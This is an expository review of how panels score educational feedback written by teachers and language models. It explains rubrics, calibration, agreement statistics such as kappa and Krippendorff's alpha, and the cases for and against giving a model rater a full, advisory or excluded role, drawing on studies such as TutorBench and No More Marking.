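# Language models as raters alongside teachers in scoring educational feedback

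## How panels score educational feedback and how agreement is measured

Educational feedback tells a student what is right in a piece of work, what is wrong, and what to try next. Teachers and teaching assistants have long written it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write it too, as comments on essays, hints on programming exercises or turns in a tutoring conversation. A feedback response is any one such text addressed to a student. To find out how good these responses are, researchers often assemble a panel of several raters who score the same responses against a shared written guide, called a rubric. Some panels now include a language model as one of the raters, called a model rater. A mixed panel has at least one human rater and at least one model rater.

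People score feedback for different reasons, and the reason determines how much harm an error does. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 people with teaching experience to compare tutors using 210 pairs of short dialogues about grade-school maths problems, with five raters per pair. In each pair, one dialogue was led by a human tutor and the other by a system running on a language model, and the researchers did not tell the raters that any tutor was a machine. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a model rater scores the open-ended responses of nine candidate models, is closer to what a school needs when it has to pick a model. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used scores to train a model. Their model rater checks feedback against 166 yes-or-no items, and the fraction that the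 feedback satisfies becomes part of the reward from which the model learns. Errors do more harm here than in a comparison of tutors, where they produce one wrong conclusion, because the model learns to repeat whatever the rater mistook for quality.

Scoring feedback is a different task from scoring student work. The model that Jin and colleagues trained reads a student's essay, writes feedback on it and then marks the essay. Its marks matched those of human markers with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.803, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure does not measure whether the feedback was useful, so the researchers assessed the feedback separately, using the rubric items and asking people which of two pieces of feedback they preferred. In *iRULER* (2026), two university writing tutors and a model reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88, but they were also scoring essays. Feedback has no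 single right version to compare with because, as Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, a tutor can answer the same mistake in several ways that are all good teaching.

### From rubric to final score

In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) ran a panel with all the usual stages. Students in an introductory Python course had described in plain English what short pieces of code do. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 feedback responses to 90 of these descriptions, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote another 90. Three of the researchers scored all 360 responses. One had taught the course, one had been a teaching assistant on it, and one had no experience with its students.

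The researchers began with a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what a response must do to earn each score. The five criteria are acknowledging what the student got right, identifying an issue, guiding the student towards an improvement, concealing the answer, and writing conversationally. Each is worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The researchers considered a scale from 0 to 3 but dropped it because they could not reliably tell four levels apart.

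The three raters then calibrated over three rounds. In each round, they scored the same 20 responses separately, half written by teaching assistants and half by the model, then met to settle their differences and refine the rubric. In *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025), two experts classifying study prompts written by language models also formally measured their agreement between rounds. They merged two categories they could not distinguish, measured again on the categories where agreement had been poor, and only then labelled alone. Calibration affects how to read any later agreement figure, because raters who have discussed sixty cases share habits as well as a rubric, and a new rater who has only the rubric may not match them as well.

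In the main round, raters work alone so that seeing another score doesn't pull their own toward it, an effect called anchoring. They are also blind to the source of each response, which guards against prejudice for or against machines. Chen and colleagues hid the source but showed raters the question and the student's answer. Blinding has limits, though, because a response's style can reveal who or what wrote it. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams built software to identify which of nine tutors, human or model, had written a response. The best entry scored 96.98 out of 100 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy. People may be much worse at this. Chen and colleagues cite a small German study in which 13 of the 22 students who guessed the source of their feedback were right.

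To combine the raters' scores, Chen and colleagues took the median (the middle score) for each criterion and added the five medians to get a total out of 10. Suppose three raters give a hint 2, 2 and 0 for concealment. The median is 2 and the mean is 1.33. The median protects the result from one eccentric rater, but here it also ignores the only rater who noticed that the hint gives the answer away. The mean takes that rater's 0 into account, but it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, hold that a mean is not meaningful for ranked categories like these. Chen and colleagues found the difference between 0 and 1 much larger than the difference between 1 and 2, which is also a reason to be wary of adding medians, as they did.

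Some panels instead discuss their scores until they agree. For *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), two of the authors labelled 300 responses without seeing each other's labels, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater can dominate such a discussion. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that if nobody records how the raters settled their differences, the procedure can erase legitimate disagreements, in which two good teachers read the same hint differently. This matters because the combined or agreed score commonly becomes the reference score, which researchers treat as correct when they check a model.

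Researchers usually add a model rater at the scoring stage. Chen and colleagues gave o1 the full rubric and all 360 responses but did not include it in the calibration. Any shortfall in its agreement with the human raters may therefore be partly due to this lack of preparation.

### Scaffolding and the other things a rubric separates

Scaffolding is help that lets a student take the next step without doing that step for them. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues take the idea from a 1976 paper by Wood and co-authors, in which the tutor controls parts of a problem so that the student can solve it. In an example that Maurya and colleagues used to train their annotators, a tutor asks what 5 times 6 is, and the student says 50. The tutor replies that 50 is 5 times 10, that 5 times 6 is something else, and invites another try. The student now knows what went wrong but still has to work out the answer.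 Saying "it's 30" would have been answer leakage, which is feedback that gives away the solution, or the missing piece of it, to a student who could still work it out.

Many hints fall between these two. A tutor might say that 5 times 5 is 25 and one more 5 is needed. That leaves a real step for a child just learning multiplication, but almost nothing for an older one. Thomas and colleagues observe that one expert may code a hint as effective scaffolding while another, with an equally valid view of teaching, codes it as giving away the answer.

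Rubrics split feedback quality into parts, often including identifying the error, giving guidance, withholding the answer, making the next step clear (actionability) and tone. Before 2024, each research group chose its own set. Maurya and colleagues merged four earlier schemes into one taxonomy of eight dimensions and published it with MRBench, a set of 192 maths conversations with 1,596 tutor responses written by seven language models and human tutors.

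| Dimension | What the rater judges | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Whether the tutor noticed the student's mistake | Yes |
| Mistake location | Whether the tutor pointed to where a real mistake lies | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Whether the tutor gave a final answer, right or wrong | No |
| Providing guidance | Whether the tutor offered correct and relevant help, such as a hint | Yes |
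| Actionability | Whether the student can tell what to do next | Yes |
| Coherence | Whether the response fits what the student said before | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Encouraging, neutral or offensive | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Whether the response sounds natural | Yes |

Most dimensions have three labels: yes, to some extent, and no. Annotators had to judge each dimension independently, since a response can do well on one and poorly on another. For example, a tutor who writes only "24 × 10 = ?" gives the student something to do but no guidance. Separate scores also show trade-offs that a single grade would hide. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, located the student's mistake in 84% of its responses but withheld the answer in only 53%. Expert human tutors located the mistake in 63% of theirs and withheld the answer in 91%, so which is the better tutor depends on how much a school values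 each dimension.

Four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science produced the MRBench labels. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they reasoned that a rater who understands middle-school maths can judge a response as a student would. That is defensible, but a model that matches these labels has matched the judgements of trained non-teachers.

Later studies have dropped, combined or subdivided the MRBench dimensions. Kochmar and colleagues based their contest, which drew over 50 teams, on four of them: mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. They left out human-likeness because current models nearly always sound human, and they included the withholding of answers under guidance. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found the dimensions often too precise for deciding which of two conversations is better. They used four broad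 qualities instead (engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness) and counted the first five MRBench dimensions as forms of scaffolding. By contrast, *SocraticRepair* (2026), on tutoring for program debugging, gives separate scores for stepwise scaffolding, how the guidance progresses and premature disclosure of the answer. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, raters place each response on a scale according to how much work remains for the student. At one level, the tutor gives an approach that the student must still adapt to the task; at the next, the tutor has already applied it and the student can use the result directly.

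Whether a rubric scores guidance and withholding the answer separately can affect how well raters agree. Under the rubric of Chen and colleagues, a response that walks the student through the correct answer can earn full marks for guidance and zero for concealment. One teaching response in their data received those scores after telling a student outright that the function always prints the smaller number first. If the rubric had only a single score for "helpfulness", two raters could disagree about this response without either misreading it.

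### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand and it flatters. Two raters who give nearly everything the top mark will match most of the time whatever they have noticed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned scores at random but kept their own proportions of high and low scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement below chance.

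Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 2 against a 0 counts no more than a 2 against a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that received score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 2, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

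Both statistics compare two raters at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha can compare any number. Alpha equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst can define disagreement to suit categories, ranks or numbers. Alpha also works with missing scores, as long as each response has at least two, according to *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. That suits a school where teachers divide the responses among themselves. Fleiss' kappa, which Maurya and colleagues report for their pilot (0.65), also handles several raters but ignores order, so a disagreement between "yes" and "no" counts the same as one between "yes" and "to some extent". Other statistics describe the panel's averaged scores. One is the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in those averages that reflects real differences between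 the things scored.

Correlation is a poor substitute for any of these because it ignores severity and leniency, a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same material. If a teacher scores five hints 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a model scores them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though they agree on no hint and quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.68. With a pass mark of 3, two hints would pass on the teacher's scores and four on the model's. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with maths tutoring experience scored tutor responses, and the rank correlation with the model's scores was 0.707 for overall quality. The paper calls this strong agreement, but the figure shows only that the model and the tutors ranked the responses in a similar order. It would have been the same if the model had scored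 every response two points higher. Correlation is enough for choosing the better of two tutors, but not for applying a pass mark or for averaging a model's scores with those of teachers who each saw different responses.

Kappa has a weakness of its own, and feedback data are prone to it. Take two raters who mark 100 responses pass or fail. Both pass the same 94. Each also fails 3 that the other passes, and there is no response that both fail. Exact agreement is 94%. Each rater passes 97 of the 100, so the agreement expected by chance is

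$$P_e = 0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.9418$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx -0.03$$

Two raters who match on 94 of 100 responses thus agree slightly less often than chance would predict. If they still disagree on six responses but agree on 47 passes and 47 fails, exact agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa is 0.88. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, report a kappa of −0.05 for a case similar to the first, in which both raters pass 90 responses and each rater alone fails another 5. They credit Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing the paradox in 1990. Krippendorff's alpha does not avoid the problem, since it is also about −0.03 in the case with 94 joint passes. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the problem as common to all kappa-type measures.

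The low figure still matters, because each of the six responses that one rater failed was passed by the other. If the panel is meant to catch bad feedback, these scores give no evidence that it can. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on each verdict separately, which here gives 97% for passes and 0% for fails. These two figures are more useful than a replacement coefficient. Gwet's AC1, a popular replacement, and the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer, both come to 0.94 in this example. Both are close to the rate of exact agreement and, like it, hide the 0% for fails.

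Nearly every response that Chen and colleagues scored earned full marks for its conversational style. Their human raters gave identical scores on that criterion 92% to 94% of the time, yet quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. Raters 1 and 2 had the highest exact agreement, at 93.9%, but the lowest kappa. Raters 1 and 3 matched slightly less often, at 93.1%, and their kappa was almost twice as high. The two pairs' disagreements were almost the same size when weighted by the square of the distance between scores. Their kappas differed because the agreement expected by chance differed, and that depends on how often each rater used the rare lower scores. In the contest that Kochmar and colleagues ran, about 74% of the test responses had the label "yes" for mistake identification, so software that always answered "yes" would have been right that often.

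Fixed thresholds for kappa are hard to defend. One convention calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* sets out another, which calls values from 0.4 up to 0.75 "fair to good", so a kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" under the first and "fair to good" under the second. Geijer and colleagues add that kappa values from different studies cannot be compared reliably, because each depends on the mix of scores in its own study. Thomas and colleagues would use the coefficient to find where raters disagree and why, without setting a pass mark.

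A better benchmark for a model is how well humans agree with one another on the same responses. In *ELBench*, pairs of human annotators averaged 0.856 on quadratic weighted kappa, and the chosen model rater reached 0.83 against the human reference labels. *SocraticRepair* had only one human rater, a third-year computer science student who scored 40 tutor turns and whose kappa with the model ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. Without a second human rater, readers cannot tell whether those figures are high or low for the task, or whether an experienced teacher would have agreed with the student, the model or neither.

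## Three views on giving a language model a place on the panel

Even when a model agrees with teachers as often as they agree with one another, a panel still has to decide how to use its score. Suppose a teacher gives a hint 2 out of 2 for withholding the answer, and a model gives it 0. If the model is a full rater, its score counts like any other and the hint averages 1. If the model is only an adviser, a second teacher scores the hint because of the disagreement. If that teacher also gives 2, the hint keeps its 2, because only the teachers' scores count. If the hint belongs to a set that researchers will use to test models, they may want teachers alone to set the reference score, and the model's 0 then counts as an error.

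Each arrangement has serious defenders, and some organisations have used more than one.

### A model as a full rater

The case for making a language model a full rater starts with the faults of human raters. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), written for ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, lists these faults. Human raters can be too severe or too lenient, avoid both ends of the scale, let one strong feature raise their opinion of everything else, or change their standard over time. Large tests have two people read each essay to guard against these faults, but this is expensive at the scale of the GRE, which more than 655,000 people took in 2012, writing over 1.3 million responses.

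Feedback has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) imagines an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. The essays and feedback total 85,000 words. Anyone scoring that feedback properly has to read the essays too, so a panel of three would read 255,000 words between them for a single assignment.

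Testing companies have used machines as second raters for decades. In 1966 Ellis Page scored 276 high-school essays with a program that measured 32 features of the text, and Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, report that its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores. Until February 1999, two people scored each essay on the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, on a six-point scale, and a third stepped in if they differed by more than one point. ETS then replaced one of the two with a program called e-rater and kept the rule for calling in a third. According to Burstein, Leacock and Swartz, in *Automated Evaluation of Essays and Short Answers*, e-rater scored over 750,000 essays and differed from the human reader by more than a point on fewer than 3% of them, about as often as two human readers did.

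Agreement within one point on a six-point scale is a lenient test. *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005) tested IntelliMetric, e-rater's successor, on six GMAT questions, and even a crude program that used only word counts came within a point of the human score on 70% to 77% of essays. Exact matches are a stricter and more informative test. On these too, IntelliMetric agreed with human readers about as often as they agreed with each other, on 54% to 62% of essays in both cases.

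Besides saving money, mixing the two kinds of rater can catch more problems than either would alone, provided their weaknesses differ. Rudner and colleagues planted 78 fake essays among the real ones. IntelliMetric caught every essay that copied the question or repeated its own paragraphs, but it had trouble with essays written in answer to a different question. The test's owners did not worry much about this, since a human reader would spot an essay on the wrong topic. Zhang describes a very long essay containing 37 repetitions of several paragraphs. An early version of e-rater gave it the top score, while human raters gave it the lowest score possible.

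ETS at first used e-rater, an automated scorer, only to check human scores on GRE essays. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) then used six samples of essays to argue for combining the human and machine scores. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* now lists an e-rater score as part of the essay evaluation. According to Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, the essay score is currently the average of the human and machine scores when they are close, and of two human scores when they are not.

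This history supports a procedure (one person, one machine and a rule for large gaps between their scores) more than any particular language model. ETS fitted e-rater to essays that people had already scored, ideally 265 for each question, whereas a general-purpose language model usually gets only a rubric and instructions. e-rater also gives the same essay the same score every time, but a language model may not, as Williamson (2026) points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*. All these machines also scored student essays rather than feedback.

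#### TutorBench

For feedback itself, the most developed example is a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that sells data services to AI developers. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, had language models explain, correct or give hints in 1,490 tutoring situations, in six science and maths subjects at high-school level. Subject experts wrote an ideal response to each situation, then broke it down into between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria, 15,220 in total. One model rater, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, applies all of them. An ordinary criterion has a weight of 1 and a critical one 5, while some kinds of harmful behaviour, such as giving away the answer when the student needed a hint, have a weight of −5. The score of a response is

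$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Take a hint with four criteria: it names the student's misconception (5), asks a guiding question (1), sounds friendly (1) and reveals the answer (−5). A hint that does the three good things and keeps the answer back scores 7/7, or 1. If the rater decides that it also reveals the answer, the score falls to 2/7, or about 0.29.

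To check the model rater, Srinivasa and colleagues collected ratings from 69 experts, three for each of 2,475 criteria. The experts agreed with one another at an average rate of 0.75, and the model agreed with them at 0.78. In *TutorBench*, the company's announcement of the benchmark, Siegel (2025) calls the model a "highly effective and scalable alternative to manual evaluation". The model saves a lot of human work, since testing one new tutor on the whole benchmark takes 15,220 verdicts, or 45,660 if three people give each one.

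The 0.78 agreement rate is not corrected for chance, though. It also counts every criterion equally, even though a wrong verdict on answer leakage can remove most of a response's score. On the critical criteria, the model had an F1 score of 0.82 against the experts' majority verdict, compared with 0.91 for the best individual expert. That comparison favours the expert, whose own vote counted toward the majority.

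A bigger reservation is that people had done much of the judging before the model started. An expert had listed what a good hint for a particular student with a particular misconception should contain, and the model checked a response against that list. The agreement figures are good evidence that a model can do this checking, but much weaker evidence that a model with only a general rubric can judge for itself whether a hint leaves the student enough to do.

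Using one set of criteria for everything also means using it for responses it doesn't suit. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to promote deeper learning, scored 46.9% on TutorBench, while GPT-5 without study mode scored 55.3%. Study mode often gives part of an explanation and then asks the student a question, so it misses criteria that expect a complete response. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not suit such responses, and they left study mode off the main ranking. They add that study mode's complete responses also scored lower, because they were shorter and met fewer criteria.

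#### No More Marking

No More Marking, an assessment company with about 2,500 schools as customers, puts models beside teachers in a different way. It uses comparative judgement, in which a judge looks at two pieces of work and picks the better one, without giving either a mark. Many judges make many such choices, and software then finds the position on a scale for each piece that best accounts for its wins and losses. A standard model for this, named after Bradley and Terry, is

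$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the positions of the two pieces. If they are level, each wins half the time. If A is one unit higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, about 88%.

Comparative judgement gets rid of severity and leniency, because a harsh judge who dislikes both pieces still has to choose one. It also reduces the effect of one bad decision, because many examiners judge each piece. AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, a guide from an English exam board, counts this as the method's biggest advantage. The method ranks the pieces but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. To find that out, organisers have to include pieces whose standard they already know, as AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* explains.

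No More Marking used only human judges until 2025. It now recommends that models make 90% of the choices and teachers 10%. It says this is enough for teachers to see every piece twice, which implies about twenty comparisons per piece. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers one round of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 14. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the models agreed with 83% of them. Most disagreements were over pieces close together on the scale. Only 324 disagreements, or 0.24% of all the teachers' choices, involved a gap of more than 80 points on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700.

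How good 83% is depends on how often human judges agree with each other. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, say that two people agree about 85% of the time on creative writing. The Research Schools Network gives 85% to 90% for teachers in English trials and 80% to 85% for AI, a somewhat wider gap. Christodoulou and Wheadon also find that their AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do, but they don't treat this as proof of quality, because a model that measured only essay length would also be very consistent.

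No More Marking, where Christodoulou is director of education and Wheadon is chief executive, has a commercial stake in AI judging. It advertises that AI judges can cut two hours of marking to six minutes. Christodoulou reviews the large disagreements herself and attributes most of them to human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading bad handwriting. Her explanation is plausible, and the company publishes examples, but reviewing disagreements cannot reveal the pieces that teachers and models both misjudged.

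No More Marking's early failure may matter more for feedback panels than its later success. The company first asked language models to mark each piece of writing, but dropped the approach because the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. Most panels ask a model rater to mark each response in the same way. A model could instead compare pairs of feedback responses, as human raters did with tutoring dialogues for Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, but success with essays would not guarantee success with feedback. No More Marking's *AI assessments for KS3 English Literature* warns that AI can be brittle, and that what works for writing may not work even for literature.

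Thomas and colleagues call a model on the panel an "equal-party annotator" and describe a test that researchers can run before it replaces a human rater. The researchers compare the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. The model passes if it matches the group's consensus at least as well as an individual person does.

### A model that advises while a human decides

Zhang describes a way to get some of a machine's consistency without including its score in the result. A person and the machine both score the essay. If their scores are close, the human score stands. Otherwise, another person reads the essay. The GRE used e-rater this way before ETS moved to combined scores.

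In 2013 the main reason for caution was that the software could not judge an argument, check a fact or recognise creativity. Language models have weakened that reason considerably, but the argument about responsibility has lasted. In an interview with Tes, a magazine for teachers, the AI researcher Pontus Stenetorp asked whether he was supposed to fire the AI when it got something wrong. He accepts that people are biased, but a person can explain a judgement and answer for it.

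Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, takes a similar position. Its rules do not allow AI alone to determine a student's mark, but it supports work on using AI to check human marking. Williamson, who wrote her paper for Ofqual, sees promise in this use. She argues that there must be evidence that a system's marks reflect the qualities the exam is meant to assess, as well as evidence that they agree with human marks. The more the AI influences the outcome, and the more depends on that outcome, the stronger the evidence has to be. Her subject is national qualifications, but the principle also applies to scoring educational feedback. A researcher who compares two styles of hint needs less evidence than a school district that will use the scores to choose a tutor for every student.

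Some researchers who build educational systems keep model raters in a supporting role for practical reasons. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, compared three systems that write learning activities. Twenty maths and science teachers assessed activities from each system, and a model rater scored a larger set of 120 to complement the teachers' assessments. The teachers' rubric scores barely differed between systems, but their written comments strongly favoured the activities from one system, which they found more creative and readier for the classroom. A panel that collected only scores, whether from teachers or models, would have missed most of this preference.

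*MathTutorBench (2025)* uses automatic scoring for a still narrower purpose, to help developers compare tutoring models quickly and cheaply. It explicitly does not aim to replace human studies of learning outcomes. A developer with thirty versions of a tutor could use it to decide which three to test with students.

When a model advises a human rater, it matters which of them scores first. In the arrangement Zhang describes, the human does, and the model's score is then used to confirm the human score or call it into question. If the model's label comes first, the rater may simply adopt it. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became less accurate when a model suggested wrong labels. They prefer to have a second model pick out labels that look doubtful and send them to people to redo.

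Human review also takes time, and Williamson admits that it is hard to provide without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive. Reviewers may be tempted to treat it as a formality. Copeland worries that students lose access to their instructor's expertise when the instructor hardly engages with feedback drafted by AI. The same could happen with scoring if a model's scores determined which comments reached students and the teacher only clicked to approve.

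### Humans alone for the reference scores

Testing a model against reference scores that include its own is partly circular. Suppose two teachers and a model each pass or fail a set of responses, and the majority verdict becomes the reference. Whenever the teachers disagree, the model's verdict decides the majority, so it is counted as correct. If the teachers disagree on a quarter of the responses, a model that scored by coin toss would match the reference 62.5% of the time, because it would match on all of that quarter and on half of the rest. If the reference came from the teachers alone and covered only the responses they agreed on, the same model would match it 50% of the time.

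Researchers who rely on model raters tend to respect this point in practice. Srinivasa and colleagues checked their model raters against the majority vote of three human experts, with no vote for the model. No More Marking keeps human judgements in every assessment, partly to monitor the AI against them. Christodoulou also wants to keep them because students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate.

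The case for human reference scores is strongest when a model also wrote the responses. Thomas and colleagues call the danger "circular validation", in which one AI system approves another's output and any bias or faulty reasoning they share looks like quality. They mention biases towards neat formatting and towards text with citations, neither of which makes a hint better for a student. A model scoring a poor hint might have the same blind spots as a model that wrote it, but would not usually share those of a teacher.

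For difficult cases, Thomas and colleagues recommend treating expert judgement as a more credible standard than agreement among whoever did the labelling, and they want researchers to say who the experts were. They do not want to ban models from annotation, but they object to treating a model's agreement with another model, or even with people, as sufficient evidence that the labels mean what they should.

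Human scores can be wrong too, which is the most serious difficulty for the view that people alone should set the standard. If most of No More Marking's large disagreements really were human slips, a reference made of single human decisions would have counted correct model decisions as errors. Using more human raters would reduce that problem but cost more. A cheaper option is to use models to find the cases worth another look. Thomas and colleagues describe a project in which two experts reviewed cases on which models disagreed and settled on new labels together, which proved more reliable than the originals.

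That compromise leaves every final decision to experts, but it favors the model under test if human labels are reviewed only when the model disagrees with them. Reviewers would then correct human errors that the model contradicted but never see the errors it shared. The model's agreement with the reference would rise partly because reviewers had checked only the disagreements. Also reviewing a random sample of agreements would show how large this effect is.

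### Where the views part

Few of these disagreements are about principle alone. Someone who favours a full rater for one panel might want only an adviser, or no model at all, for another, depending on the answers to six questions:

1. How closely do models agree with teachers when they score feedback, compared with how closely teachers agree with one another?
2. Why do models and teachers give different scores for scaffolding, and is the difference a mistake by the model or a reasonable difference of opinion about teaching?
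3. Does adding a model make the panel's combined scores more reliable, or does it mainly add one rater's errors many times over?
4. What goes wrong when a model scores responses that it, or a similar model, wrote?
5. Do teachers keep their own judgement once they can see a model's score?
6. Whose scores better predict what students go on to learn?

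## How closely models agree with teachers

Chen and colleagues had three people and a language model, OpenAI's o1, score the same 360 feedback responses against the same rubric. On the total out of 10, quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.55 and 0.58 for the three pairs of human raters, and between 0.31 and 0.41 for each human paired with o1. The table gives the range of kappas for each criterion and the average share of responses to which a pair gave the same score.

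| Criterion | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, human and o1 | Same score, two humans | Same score, human and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging what is right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 | 75% | 58% |
| Identifying an issue | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 | 69% | 57% |
| Guiding the student | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 | 81% | 64% |
| Concealing the answer | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 | 78% | 75% |
| Writing conversationally | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 | 93% | 93% |

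Nearly every response earned full marks for conversational style, so the scores on that criterion reveal little about agreement. Of the other criteria, o1 came closest to the humans on concealing the answer. Its lowest kappa there, 0.53, is higher than the kappa between any two humans on identifying an issue. Chen and colleagues describe o1's kappas as generally about 0.1 lower than the humans' own, but this understates the gap on acknowledging, identifying and guiding, where the averages differ by more than 0.2.

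Most of the extra disagreements with o1 were by one point. Two humans differed by one point on 14% to 15% of criterion scores, while a human and o1 did so on 22% to 23%. Two-point gaps were only slightly more common with o1. Some one-point gaps matter more than others. Chen and colleagues considered any response with a 0 on one criterion unacceptable, but they saw a 1 instead of a 2 for identifying an issue as a minor loss.

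Small gaps between model and human ratings can still change who looks like a good teacher. The human raters gave one teaching assistant's feedback an average of 9.63 and another's 7.03, but o1 rated the two roughly equal. o1's tendency to overrate its own feedback can't explain this, since people wrote both sets.

The comparison was uneven, though, because o1 took no part in the calibration. The published kappas also cover all 360 responses, including the 60 that the humans had discussed. In the worst case, if the figures used the humans' agreed scores for those 60, their exact agreement on the other 300 would be about 75% instead of 79%, still above o1's 69%. Including those 60 responses therefore does not account for the gap, but the habits that the humans formed while discussing them might. Comparing o1 with a fourth person who had only the rubric would have been fairer.

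None of the three human raters was a practising schoolteacher, so the study measures agreement with university researchers who know one programming course well. The model, o1, is also old. The feedback dates from late 2024, when o1 was the best of three OpenAI models that Chen and colleagues tried as raters on a small sample.

Other early models produced similar results. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koutcheme and co-authors, in which GPT-4 judged feedback on 150 help requests from programming students. Its kappa with human experts was 0.48 on whether the feedback identified all the problems, 0.40 on whether it contained no invented ones, and 0.22 on whether it identified at least one. GPT-4 was also more lenient than the experts.

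### The human ceiling

A model's kappa of 0.41 looks poor beside a perfect 1, but much less poor if two humans reach only 0.58. Researchers therefore often treat the agreement between two humans as the most that anyone could expect of a model. This makes sense when the humans agree fairly well, but less so in some studies of feedback, where they barely agree at all.

Chen and colleagues describe one such example, from a 2025 paper by Scarlatos and co-authors on training a model to tutor. Two people evaluated tutor turns in 50 cases, and their rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15. They also ranked the turns by how likely each was to lead the student to a correct answer, and those rankings had a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.06. GPT-4o's rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with the two people's scores, higher than the correlation between the people's own scores.

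That result sounds paradoxical but has a simple explanation. Suppose each teacher's score is the sum of a judgement that all teachers share, $S$, and some noise of the teacher's own. If the noise is independent and equally large for everyone, the correlation between two teachers is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the shared judgement and $\sigma_N^2$ is the variance of the noise. A rater who reported the shared judgement exactly, with no noise, would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with each teacher. Since $r$ is below 1, its square root is larger. Two teachers who correlate at 0.15 leave room for a model to reach 0.39 with each of them, and at 0.56 the limit is 0.75.

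Agreement between humans is therefore not a strict ceiling on how closely a model can agree with them. Srinivasa and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 matched experts slightly more often than the experts matched one another, which may simply mean that the model was less noisy than a typical expert. By the same reasoning, o1 fell further short than a comparison with humans suggests. Its kappa on the total score averaged 0.34, compared with 0.56 between two humans and about 0.75 that a noiseless rater could have reached. The last figure is a rough estimate because kappa is not quite a correlation.

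When human raters barely agree with each other, the claim that a model "agrees as well as a human" is almost meaningless. In the Scarlatos study, the two annotators' rankings of tutor turns had a tau of 0.06, barely better than the 0 expected between either annotator and a random ranking. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.27 is also weak evidence of agreement, because a correlation from 50 cases has a margin of error of almost 0.3 either way.

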